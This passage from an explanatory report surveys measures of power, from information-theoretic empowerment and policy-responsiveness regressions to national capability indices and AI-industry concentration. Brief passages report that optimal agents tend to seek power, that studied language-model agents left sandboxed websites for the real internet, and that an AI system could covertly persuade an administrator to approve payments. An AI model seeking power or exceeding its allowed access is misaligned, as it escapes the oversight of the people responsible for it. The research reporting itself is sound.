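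If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can bring about. Someone who can bring about 4 different outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can bring about 1,024 has 10. Someone with ten buttons that all open the same door has 0 bits. Unreliability reduces empowerment. Two buttons with different effects give 1 bit if they always work, but 0.53 bits if each has the other's effect one time in ten.

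The logarithm is useful because it makes the bits from independent choices add up. If one switch has 4 settings and an independent second switch also has 4, a person who controls both can bring about 4 × 4 = 16 outcomes, which is 2 + 2 = 4 bits. The logarithm also compresses ratios. The person with 1,024 outcomes has 256 times as many as the person with 4, but only 5 times as many bits. Zero has a clear meaning on both scales, since 0 bits means that nothing the actor does makes a difference. Anyone who calls one person "five times as powerful" or "256 times as powerful" has to say which scale they are using.

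Choosing between bits and outcomes could determine how a machine compares with the human range. Suppose people have between 10 and 20 bits, or roughly a thousand to a million outcomes, and a machine has 30 bits, or about a billion outcomes. The machine's lead over the most powerful person equals the width of the human range when measured in bits, but is about a thousand times that width when measured in outcomes. Replacing an ability scale with its exponential causes the same problem for test scores.

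The number of outcomes also depends on how finely the researcher describes the world. A person who can switch each of 1,000 lights on or off has 1,000 bits. A person who can decide which of four candidates becomes president has 2 bits, unless the description also includes what each president would do. Nearly everyone would say the second person has more power, because people care more about presidents than about patterns of lights.

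Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case where this leads to the wrong choice. A person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot can provide one of two control panels. The first panel has seven switches, none of which helps the person reach a goal. At each move, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. The second panel lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits. A robot that tries to maximise the person's empowerment would provide the first panel.

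### Average attainable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues brought goals into the definition by measuring the power of a situation as the value an ideal actor could obtain from it, averaged over many possible goals. Their full definition adds up rewards over time and gives later rewards less weight, but a single choice shows how it works. Each reachable outcome gets a random value between 0 and 1, and the actor takes the best one. Over many sets of values, the actor obtains an average of 1/2 with one reachable outcome, 2/3 with two, and k/(k + 1) with k.

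| Measure | 4 outcomes | 1,024 outcomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes | 4 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Empowerment in bits | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Average attainable value | 0.8 | 0.999 | 1.25 |

Someone who can already choose among many outcomes can usually find one that is nearly ideal, so a thousand more add little. But this result depends on which goals are possible. Additional options would matter more if a few outcomes could be far more valuable than the rest. With exponentially distributed values, for example, the averages would be about 2.1 and 7.5, a ratio of 3.6.

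Turner and his coauthors used this measure to show that, in certain environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep more options open. Their theorem concerns ideal actors and does not measure how much power any existing person or machine has.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine these ideas in a measure of human power that an AI system could be designed to increase. They start with a list of possible goals and estimate the probability V that the person would reach each goal if he or she pursued it. The person's power in bits is then

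W = log₂ (sum of V² over all goals)

Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as under empowerment. Heitzig and Potham square the probabilities so that reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two different results of its own, makes four goals reachable with probability 1/2 each, which gives log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

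The estimates of V allow for human mistakes, so this measure connects capability with power. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose the right action more often when they are more rational or have fewer options. In their model, a person with a rationality of 2 and four options picks the intended one about 71% of the time and has about 1 bit of power. This person would have the most power with about six options. With 1,024 options, the person would pick the intended one less than 1% of the time and have −4.2 bits, while a machine that made no mistakes would have 10 bits. Giving people and machines the same options can therefore leave them with very unequal power on this measure.

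To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham in effect assign each person a penalty of 2^−W, where W is the person's power in bits. Aggregate power is higher when the total penalty is lower. A person with 0 bits has a penalty of 1, a person with 1 bit has a penalty of 0.5, and a person with 10 bits has a penalty of about 0.001. Suppose two people each have 1 bit, so the total penalty is 1. If one of them loses that bit and has no choice left, that person's penalty alone is 1, so no finite gain by the other can make up for the loss.

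This protection can fail even among three people. If each has 1 bit, the total penalty is 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two become extremely powerful, the total falls to just over 1, which counts as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses the more general penalty 2^−ξW and proves that the loss of one person's last bit cannot be outweighed by any gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. To protect one person from the combined gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, while the 2025 paper sets it to 1.

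The aggregate is also bad at detecting concentration of power at the top. Suppose nine people have 2 bits each, and a tenth goes from 10 bits to 30. The total penalty falls from 2.251 to 2.250, a tiny improvement, even though the tenth person can now bring about roughly a million times as many outcomes. This is deliberate, as one of the 2026 paper's axioms is that adding an all-powerful person must leave the aggregate unchanged. Heitzig and Potham want to prevent people from losing power, and the measure would still get worse if the tenth person stopped the others from reaching their goals. But they acknowledge that they have not investigated how people affect one another's power, which is the main worry about anyone who controls a superintelligence.

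The aggregate excludes the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that does research to help people and shares everything it finds. People can understand only some of it, so they all gain power, but less than the system does.

### Calculations outside toy worlds

Researchers can calculate voting indices for real institutions because the treaty or the company's articles of association contain all the data they need. The other measures require a model of what an actor could bring about, and for a real person that model would have to cover most of their life.

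Most calculations have therefore used tiny artificial worlds. Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 measure in a small grid with a robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that a machine can learn helpful behaviour from such a measure, but it could not test the measure's aversion to inequality because it included only one person. Their 2026 paper still lists methods for larger worlds as future work.

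Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Empowerment and the measure based on reaching goals ranked about 79% of pairs of situations in the same order. That agreement is modest given that every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to distort the empowerment measure. Since two reasonable definitions rank about a fifth of such pairs differently, a small difference on one of them is weak evidence that one actor has more power than another.

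Some physicists have calculated a Gini coefficient for power, but only in a game. In *Power Accretion in Social Systems* (Santalla, Koroutchev and colleagues, 2019), players on a ring bet part of their power against their neighbours, and those with more power are more likely to win. They all start equal, but after many rounds about a third of them hold nearly all the power, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.7. Taxing and redistributing enough power in each period makes the players much more equal. "Power" here is a stake that helps its holder win more of it, and Santalla and colleagues make no claims about real societies.

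The most realistic estimates of empowerment are for AI systems. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied language models that browse copies of websites or use customer-service software. They trained neural networks to recognise which later page belongs to which run, with and without knowing the agent's action. The more that knowing the action helps the networks match pages to runs, the more influence the action has on what happens next. This measures the influence an agent actually exerts, while classical empowerment is the most it could exert.

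On three of four websites, agents with more estimated influence also completed more tasks in less time, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relationship. The estimates also rose when an agent found and entered a valid administrator password. Across all login attempts, the estimate averaged 0.27 bits for valid entries and −0.09 for invalid ones. Influence can't be less than zero, so the negative figure comes from errors in the approximation. These errors are large compared with the differences of interest.

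The failures resemble the panel of useless switches. One model received a high score partly because 40% of its runs on one website left the site for the real internet. In a retail task that all the models did badly, the smaller ones scored higher because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind current systems.

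Song and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. An AI system that persuaded an administrator by telephone to approve payments could therefore score low while having a great deal of power in Dahl's sense.

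## Studies of whose preferences become policy

Every American citizen has one vote in an election for governor, so a voting power index would give rich and poor the same power. But people can also influence governments through donations, lobbying and personal contacts. Political scientists have tried to measure the combined effect of voting and these other influences by comparing what rich, middle-income and poor people want with what governments then do.

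### How the studies work

The best-known data come from the political scientist Martin Gilens. He and his team collected questions from 1981–2002 national surveys that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in policy. For each question, Gilens fitted a curve to the answers to estimate support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He then checked whether the government made the change within four years. It made 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes he analysed, about a third.

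The last step is a regression, which finds the weights on each group's support that best predict which proposals the government adopts. The affluent get a positive weight if, when proposals are equally popular with middle-income people, the government usually adopts the ones more popular with the affluent. The method works only if the two groups sometimes disagree, because otherwise nobody could tell from these records which group the government was following.

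The most famous result comes from Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used the preferences of people at the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens and those of people at the 90th to represent economic elites, and they also included the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Bashir (2015) reprints their estimates.

| Group | Weight when considered alone | Weight when considered with the others |
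|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each group seems to matter when considered alone, but average citizens lose almost all their weight when the groups are considered together. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Journalists called the United States an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not. The weight for the affluent is 25 times that for average citizens, but this doesn't mean the affluent are 25 times as powerful, because the weight for average citizens can't be distinguished from zero and the ratio could therefore be almost anything.

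In his 2012 book, Gilens looked at the 723 proposals on which poor and affluent people differed by more than 10 percentage points. He estimated that when support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, the chance of adoption rises from about 20% to 47%. The same rise in support among the poor increases the chance from 34% to 35%.

Even the affluent often fail to get the policies they want. Bashir found that the government adopted 52% of the changes that at least 80% of affluent people favoured, and 47% of those that at least 80% of middle-income people favoured. It also adopted 23% of the changes that neither group favoured. Gilens and Page's full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a proposal succeeds.

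### Getting what you want without influence

Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same policies. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) used a version of Gilens's data with 1,836 questions and found that the two groups' levels of support were within 10 points of each other on 82% of them. The correlation between the groups' support was 0.94 across all questions. It was still 0.68 on the questions where they differed by more than 10 points, because they tended to rank proposals in the same order.

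In a hypothetical example from Enns, 72% of middle-income people favour more school funding and 52% favour a higher minimum wage, compared with 60% and 40% of the affluent. The groups are 12 points apart on both issues, but a government that followed either group would be more likely to fund schools than to raise the minimum wage. Enns calls this coincidental representation. He calculated that if the government had ignored the affluent and given the middle the weight that Gilens had estimated for the affluent, policy would have been about the same.

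Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, agreed that it is important to ask why the middle class doesn't elect politicians who would serve it better, but maintained that political influence is very unequal. He and Page had always said that their main point was about causes. A girl whose parents happen to choose her favourite restaurant gets the dinner she wants, but would have no say if their tastes changed. In Brian Barry's terms, she has luck, not power. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied to Gilens's more technical objections and stood by his own conclusion. That conclusion is about what people get, so it is compatible with Gilens's claim about causes.

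Other critics counted how often each group wins when the groups disagree. Bashir found that average citizens got their preferred outcome roughly as often as the affluent. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, J. Alexander Branham of the University of Texas told a conference of pollsters that the dramatic claims were probably wrong. Enns counts Branham's later paper with Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien among the studies that found similar responsiveness to different income groups.

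Equal win rates are good evidence against the claim that the rich almost always win, but they don't show equal influence. Bashir notes that average citizens favour the status quo more often than the affluent do when the two disagree, and the status quo usually prevails. Suppose that in 60 of 100 disagreements the affluent want a change that average citizens oppose, and in the other 40 average citizens want a change that the affluent oppose. A government that ignored both groups and adopted a third of all proposals would give average citizens their way in about 53 cases. If they won only 50, the affluent would have had a little more influence.

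In a reply to their critics on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page called some criticisms sensible but repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" over what their government does. Whether they are right depends on how reliable the near-zero weight is.

### Whether the near-zero weight is real

When two groups want nearly the same things, a regression has little information for separating their influence on policy, and small errors can shift most of the estimated influence to one group. Gilens and Page considered the weights from their ordinary regression implausible, so they corrected for survey errors that affect both groups' answers. This lowered the correlation between the groups' preferences from 0.94 to 0.78.

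Bashir tested the corrected method on artificial data in which he set the true weight of the affluent at 0.76 and that of average citizens at about 0.4. In more than 20% of his trials, the method still estimated the average citizens' weight at essentially zero. He calculated that the published result was only about 2.5 times as likely if their true weight was 0.03 as if it was 0.41. The result is therefore weak evidence that average citizens have almost no influence rather than about half as much as the affluent.

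The newest criticism concerns Gilens's other method, which uses only proposals on which groups differ by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data. The following invented example has equal numbers of proposals in each row.

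| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among proposals the affluent like more, adoption rises from 35% to 45% as support among the poor rises. Among those the poor like more, it also rises by 10 points. But if we combine all four rows, the government adopts 35% of proposals whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them, so the poor appear to have no influence.

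Enns found the same pattern in the real data. When he added a term for whether the affluent liked a proposal more than the poor did, the weight for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the weight for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also applied Gilens's method to 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups' support counted equally. It gave weights of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had reported. Applied to men and women, the method implies that women have no influence or even negative influence. Enns finds that hard to believe, since women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men.

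But a government that listened only to the affluent would also produce exactly these invented numbers, because the share adopted in every row is 10% plus half the support among the affluent. A government that listened only to the poor would produce the same table if, for some other reason, its adoption rate were 20 percentage points higher for proposals that the affluent like more. Enns confirmed the problem by simulating three kinds of government, this time after removing Simpson's paradox by balancing the proposals that each group liked more.

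| Whose support counts in the simulation | Estimated weight of the poor | Estimated weight of the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are nearly identical, so even the improved method can't show whose preferences the government follows. *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026) quotes Enns as believing that his research overturns Gilens's argument. His simulations support a weaker conclusion, which he also states in the paper, that the data can't show whether policy responds to particular income groups.

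Researchers still dispute why the government more often adopts proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do. A supporter of Gilens could say that influence by the affluent would produce exactly this pattern. Robert Erikson suggested that the proposals poorer people prefer may be harder to pass for other reasons, such as opposition from organised interests. Enns doubts that the pattern always helps the affluent. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The pattern would give this cut a better chance of passing, but that would hardly help the affluent, since about 83% of them did not support it.

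The evidence on organised interests is more solid, because their positions have almost no correlation with public opinion. Enns estimated weights for the public as a whole, business groups and mass-membership groups such as unions. Going from the lowest to the highest value on his scale multiplies a policy's odds of adoption by about 22 for public support, 11 for business groups and 3 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business isn't statistically significant, and Enns admits that nobody can know whether the model is right. Business groups have considerable weight in both his analysis and Gilens and Page's, while ordinary people have a great deal in his and almost none in theirs.

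### Other methods and other countries

Some researchers study legislators' votes instead of policy outcomes. Larry Bartels found that US senators responded more to the rich, but he could not rule out that members of the House of Representatives responded equally to people of different incomes. When Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated his Senate analysis with much larger samples, they found no evidence of a difference. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington used the results of direct votes instead of surveys. They compared how California's poorest and wealthiest neighbourhoods voted on 77 issues with how state legislators voted on the same proposals, and did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented.

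Wouter Schakel applied Gilens's approach to the Netherlands, and Ruben Mathisen applied it to Norway. Both found that policy reflected the preferences of the affluent much more than those of less affluent people. If they are right, American campaign finance can't be the whole explanation, since Norwegian parties get most of their money from the state. But both studies restricted the analysis to cases where the groups disagreed, a method Enns criticises, so their results could match Gilens's because of a shared error.

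Other studies, including one of Spain by Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro and one of four north-western European countries by Mathisen and colleagues, include the gap between the groups' support as a variable in the regression. Enns objects to this too. If adoption depends only on b × (support among the affluent − support among the poor), the affluent have a weight of b and the poor automatically have a weight of −b. The more the government seems to follow the affluent, the more it seems to do the opposite of what the poor want, whatever it actually does. If the regression also includes one group's level of support, it is mathematically equivalent to the original regression and has the same problems.

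Enns lists comparative work by Mads Elkjær with Torben Iversen (2020) and with Michael Klitgaard (2024) among the studies that find other kinds of differences. Results across this literature vary with the region, the party in power and the policy, and policy is sometimes closest to what people with middle or even low incomes want. An advantage for the affluent appears in several countries, but mainly in studies whose methods could produce it by mistake. Its size is unknown, and it may not exist everywhere.

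### Issues that nobody asks about

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to measuring power only by who wins open decisions, as Dahl and others did. They argued that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. Gilens's data cover some of these cases, because pollsters ask about proposals that never reach a vote in Congress, but the data don't include proposals that pollsters never ask about.

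Complete control of the agenda can therefore look like no influence. Suppose a mining magnate can stop any proposal before the public hears of it. Of 100 possible proposals, she stops the 40 that would cost her money. She lets the public decide the other 60, on which she has mild opinions unrelated to the public's.

| Proposals | Number | Adopted | In the survey data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cost her money | 40 | 0 | No |
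| She mildly favours | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| She mildly opposes | 30 | 15 | Yes |

Suppose one person has prevented every proposal that she seriously opposed. A researcher with data on only the 60 surveyed proposals would find that the government adopts half of those she favours and half of those she does not. The researcher would therefore estimate the weight of that person's preferences as zero, and the public would appear to decide everything.

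Steven Lukes added that the powerful can also shape what other people want. If the magnate owned the newspapers and persuaded most voters that new mines were good for them, the government could follow public opinion and still do what she wanted. The regression would then attribute the policy to the public's influence rather than hers. By Dahl's definition, she has power over the voters if they would otherwise have voted differently, but a survey taken after the persuasion can't show how they would have voted without it.

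Enns raises this possibility about his own results. Middle-income and affluent Americans might agree because people care about more than their own income, and Gilens had found that self-interest affects political opinions only weakly. Or they might agree because political debate hides who gains from a policy. Since the 1970s, support for redistribution among middle- and low-income Americans has largely moved in parallel with the views of the wealthy, even though inequality has grown. Both explanations fit this trend, so distinguishing them would require evidence on how people formed their opinions, such as experiments that vary what people are told.

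The regressions also count every proposal equally. Gilens's data include a 1999 plan to put $600 billion of the budget surplus into Medicare over 15 years, more than 800 times the amount in the 1986 proposal to cut Medicare. Someone who lost a hundred small decisions but won the one their fortune depended on would have a low estimated weight.

### What the estimates mean for individuals

Gilens's "affluent" people aren't especially rich. Enns puts the 90th percentile of family income in 2022 at just over $155,000, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. Page and Gilens (2017) suspected that a tiny group of multimillionaires and billionaires exert much of the influence they detected, but they can't test this with their data.

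Ordinary surveys include too few very rich people. If each of the 1,779 questions went to 1,500 randomly chosen adults, the richest 0.001% of Americans would give about 27 answers in total, or one for every 66 questions. Page, Bartels and Jason Seawright argue that researchers need special surveys to learn what very rich people want. The opinions of the very rich can't be inferred from those of the teachers in Bakersfield, and Enns presents evidence that the two groups' preferences differ.

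The estimates also don't show that any one person at the 90th percentile has much power. About 5 million American adults have incomes within one percentile of that level. Even if Gilens's estimate is entirely causal, about 3 million of them would have to change their minds to raise a proposal's chance of adoption by 27 percentage points. Dividing that increase equally among them gives each person an M, on Dahl's measure, of roughly one in ten million. A billionaire who finances a campaign or owns a television network could have a far larger effect, but no study of this kind has measured it.

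## Composite indices of national, political and AI-related power

Governments publish far more about their armies and economies than billionaires do about their influence, so researchers have measured the power of countries in more detail than that of individuals. They usually combine several weighted indicators into a single score, called a composite index. Other researchers rate how evenly power is spread within countries, and some have begun to measure it among the organisations that develop AI.

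### How an index combines indicators

Anyone who builds an index has to choose indicators, put them on a common scale (normalisation), weight them and combine the results (aggregation). If an invented country, Arland, has 9% of the world's soldiers and 2% of its economic output, and another, Borland, has 4% of the soldiers and 5% of the output, these choices determine which one ranks as more powerful.

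| Method | Arland | Borland |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two shares, equal weights | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Average with 30% weight on soldiers and 70% on output | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product), equal weights | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Average of each share as a percentage of the leading country's share | 25 | 32 |

Borland ranks above Arland when the weight on soldiers is below 3/8, and facts about the two countries can't determine whether 30% or 50% is the right weight. Borland also ranks higher on the geometric mean because its two shares are more balanced. The last row assumes that the country with the most soldiers has 30% of the world's total and that the largest economy produces 10% of the world's output. If those figures were 20% and 25%, Arland would rank higher, so the order of two countries can depend on a third country's figures.

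A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the builder repeats the calculation with other choices and checks whether the results hold. If Borland had 10% of the soldiers as well as 5% of the output, it would lead on both indicators and rank above Arland whatever the weights. But the size of its lead would still depend on the weights. Borland would score 1.1 times as much as Arland if only soldiers counted and 2.5 times as much if only output did. Dahl's comparisons of power have the same limit.

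### National power indices

The standard index in research on war is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project that J. David Singer founded in the 1960s. It has six indicators:

- total population
- urban population
- military personnel
- military spending
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption

A country's score is the average of its shares of the world total for six indicators. Three of the indicators count people and two reflect heavy industry, so a populous country can score highly while most of its people are poor. China has ranked above the United States since the 1990s, when its economy was still far smaller.

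Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading because they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. A billion people can work and fight, but the country also has to feed, police and protect them. Full accounts of these costs don't exist, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a rough estimate of the resources left after them. Doubling everyone's income quadruples a country's score, while doubling its population at the same income per person only doubles it.

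*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course text, describes another correction, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. Their "surplus domestic product" is GDP minus the minimum needed to keep the population alive. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $2 trillion, but one has 50 million people and the other has a billion. If subsistence costs $1,000 a year per person, the two countries compare as follows on each measure.

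| Measure | Smaller, richer country | Larger, poorer country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | 1 |
| Surplus domestic product | $1.95 trillion | $1 trillion | 1.95 |
| GDP per person | $40,000 | $2,000 | 20 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 | 20 |

Both corrections seem reasonable and put the richer country ahead, but they differ tenfold on how far ahead it is. There is also no strong reason to use Beckley's product rather than, say, its square root, which would rank all countries in the same order but reduce the ratio here from 20 to 4.5.

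Errors in the data can matter as much as the formula. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) gives the example of Nigeria, whose reported GDP grew by 89% overnight in 2014 because its statisticians updated their method. By Beckley's formula, Nigeria would have become about 3.6 times as powerful (1.89²), while its CINC score, which leaves out GDP, would not have changed. Military spending is also a poor proxy for power, because it rises with veterans' pensions, cost overruns and corrupt contracts, and this year's budget doesn't include tanks bought ten years ago.

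Kitchen objects, more basically, that nobody has a unit for comparing different kinds of power resource. A government can't exchange submarines for diplomatic skill at any known rate, and submarines are of little use in a dispute over tariffs. He would rather assess power separately in each domain, such as finance or the military, and ask what an advantage consists of there. In some domains a small lead brings a small benefit, while in others the leader gets nearly all of the benefit. The United States has more military aircraft than the next five countries combined, but drawing a conclusion about power from that count requires a theory of how the aircraft might be used, and against whom.

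This seems right as a criticism of single scores, but researchers can test whether an index is useful by checking whether countries with higher scores prevail, even without agreeing on what its units mean.

### Whether the stronger side prevails

Conflict researchers usually compare two states by their capability ratio, which is one state's share of their combined CINC score. If A has 0.12 and B has 0.04, A's ratio is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force.

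A measure of power can barely improve forecasts of how disputes end even if the stronger side usually wins when there is a winner. Most militarised disputes end in a stalemate, and the measure may be almost useless for predicting which ones will. Suppose that 80 of 100 disputes end in stalemate, the stronger side wins 14 and the weaker side wins 6. The stronger side then wins 70% of the 20 disputes with a winner. A forecaster who ignores strength would give each dispute an 80% chance of stalemate and each side a 10% chance of winning. One who uses it would change only the chances of winning, to 14% for the stronger side and 6% for the weaker. On the logarithmic score, a common measure of forecasting error, this reduces the error by less than 3%.

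This may be part of why studies disagree on how well resources predict success. Beckley compared several measures over two centuries of wars and disputes and found that his product predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC did. But even a perfect record would support only the product's ranking of countries. The product and its square root always predict the same winner, so counting correct predictions can't show whether one country is 20 times as powerful as another or 4.5 times.

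Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a better predictor from the same underlying data. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. So the six indicators contain information about who prevails, but the standard formula doesn't use most of it. Even so, if the ratio removes 2% of the forecasting error, a score ten times as good removes 20% and leaves 80%. The new score also applies to a particular pair of countries, which is closer to Dahl's idea of power as a relation than to a ranking of countries.

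Much of what remains depends on things that none of these indicators measure. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article on military studies, examines the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, and attributes their outcomes largely to doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to project force at a distance. Russia was far larger than Japan in 1904, but most of its army was thousands of kilometres from the fighting. Commitment also matters, and Kitchen points out that a powerful state may prevail at first and then lose interest, while a weaker opponent who cares more keeps returning to the issue. He sees power as a capacity that can fail on a given occasion, just as a good team can lose a match, so he doesn't conclude that North Vietnam was more powerful than the United States.

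Disputes are also a biased sample of conflicts of interest. *Commitment Problems*, another chapter of the course text, limits its data to pairs of countries that could plausibly fight, meaning those that are close together or include a major power. Even among these pairs, a government that is sure to lose will often give in before any dispute begins. These concessions are missing from the records for the same reason that the mining magnate's blocked proposals are missing from opinion surveys. Recorded disputes are therefore more likely to be ones in which both sides thought they had a chance.

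Carroll and Kenkel's result is therefore strong evidence against using CINC ratios to forecast outcomes, and against assuming that twice the resources brings twice the success. It is much weaker evidence about a gap in resources so large that the weaker side would never resist.

### Expert ratings of political equality

National indices treat a country as one actor. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) measures how evenly power is spread within each country by asking experts on that country to rate how far political power depends on wealth. The five-level scale runs from 0 to 4. At 0, the wealthy have a virtual monopoly on power. At 2, they have a very strong hold on it, and others have influence only on matters the wealthy care less about. At 4, the wealthy have no more power than anyone else.

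V-Dem usually seeks at least five experts for each question and country. It doesn't simply average their answers, because experts may have different thresholds for the same rating. Suppose a country's true position is 0.5 on a hidden scale. A strict expert gives a 3 only to countries above 1, and a lenient expert gives a 3 to any country above 0. The strict expert rates this country 2 and the lenient one rates it 3, even though they agree about its position.

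V-Dem uses a statistical model related to item response theory to separate experts' strictness from disagreement. The model treats experts much as test designers treat test questions. Some experts rate several countries, and many also rate short descriptions of imaginary ones. If one expert rates the same imaginary countries lower than the others do, the model treats that expert as strict and adjusts for it. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings are erratic. The result is a score with a margin of error, on a scale whose zero is arbitrary, so ratios between countries' scores are not meaningful.

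The model can't correct an error that all the experts share. If they all judge a country by its general reputation, or have all become more pessimistic about politics, their agreement will look like accuracy. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that such pessimism could explain part of the recent decline in democracy scores, because objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little change. V-Dem's researchers dispute this, partly because leaders can weaken a democracy in ways that such indicators miss.

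The rating for wealth is especially exposed to this problem because experts, like survey researchers, can't observe influence directly. An expert on the United States who had read Gilens and Page would probably choose a low level, and one persuaded by Enns might choose a higher one. The rating would then reflect the academic debate without adding evidence to it. The rating is more useful for large contrasts, such as that between a country where landowners choose the government and one with strong unions and labour parties, and for countries that have no usable opinion surveys.

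### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, is meant to measure how AI is changing the balance of power between groups in society. It describes one actor's power over another in four main dimensions. Three are Dahl's bases, means and scope, and the fourth, degree, is his change in probability. The index also includes the costs to both sides, much as Harsanyi did, and the number and importance of the actors affected.

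They start with four groups, and their examples suggest the kinds of indicators an index might include.

| Group | Examples of bases | Examples of means |
|---|---|---|
| Technology sector | Money, data, computing power, capable models | Hiring researchers, funding research, shaping laws |
| Governments | Budgets for buying AI | Passing laws, setting standards |
| Academia | Its position as educator and producer of research | Training AI researchers, setting scientific priorities |
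| Civil society | Data ownership, public attention, policy expertise | Audits, lawsuits, advocacy |

For example, a technology company could use its money to fund a university laboratory. The laboratory's choice of research topics is within the scope of the company's power. If the grant raises the chance that the laboratory works on a topic from 10% to 60%, the degree of the company's power is 0.5.

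The proposal is a design and contains no scores. Panels of experts from all four groups would choose the indicators by the Delphi method. In this method, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own until the answers are stable. Anonymity matters because the panels would include people with power over one another, such as academics and the companies that fund them. But stable answers show only that the experts have stopped changing their minds, and the panels could settle on indicators that are easy to agree on but measure little.

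Describing each pair of groups separately avoids the arbitrary weights of a single score, but even four groups would require at least 72 entries, six for each ordered pair. The designers leave open whether to combine these entries into an overall profile for each group. They don't aim for zero disparity, since governments ought to have more power to make regulations than companies do.

They already conclude that the technology sector is gaining the most power, because hardware has become cheaper, private investment has grown and capable models are widely available. All three are changes in bases, so the conclusion infers power from resources, a method that has worked badly for countries. The conclusion may well be correct, but the index would need data on means and degree to show it. The scheme also counts the whole public as part of civil society, so even a finished index could not show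 whether a few people within a group hold nearly all of its power.

### Concentration among AI companies

Direct measurements of the AI industry are narrower in scope. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They searched the web month by month for 36 AI model developers, together with words such as "partnership" and "investment". A language model then extracted and classified each relationship between two organisations. When the researchers checked 50 of these relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every field they checked, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

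A relationship counted as one tie for each month in which at least one document mentioned it. If the press mentioned in eight different months that Amazon supplies computing power to a developer, that would count as eight ties. Among 3,677 companies, the top 10% had 80% of the ties, and the Gini coefficient was 0.835.

| Part of the network | Companies | Top 10%'s share of ties | Gini | Equivalent number of equal companies |
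|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.780 | 83 |
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 | 18 |
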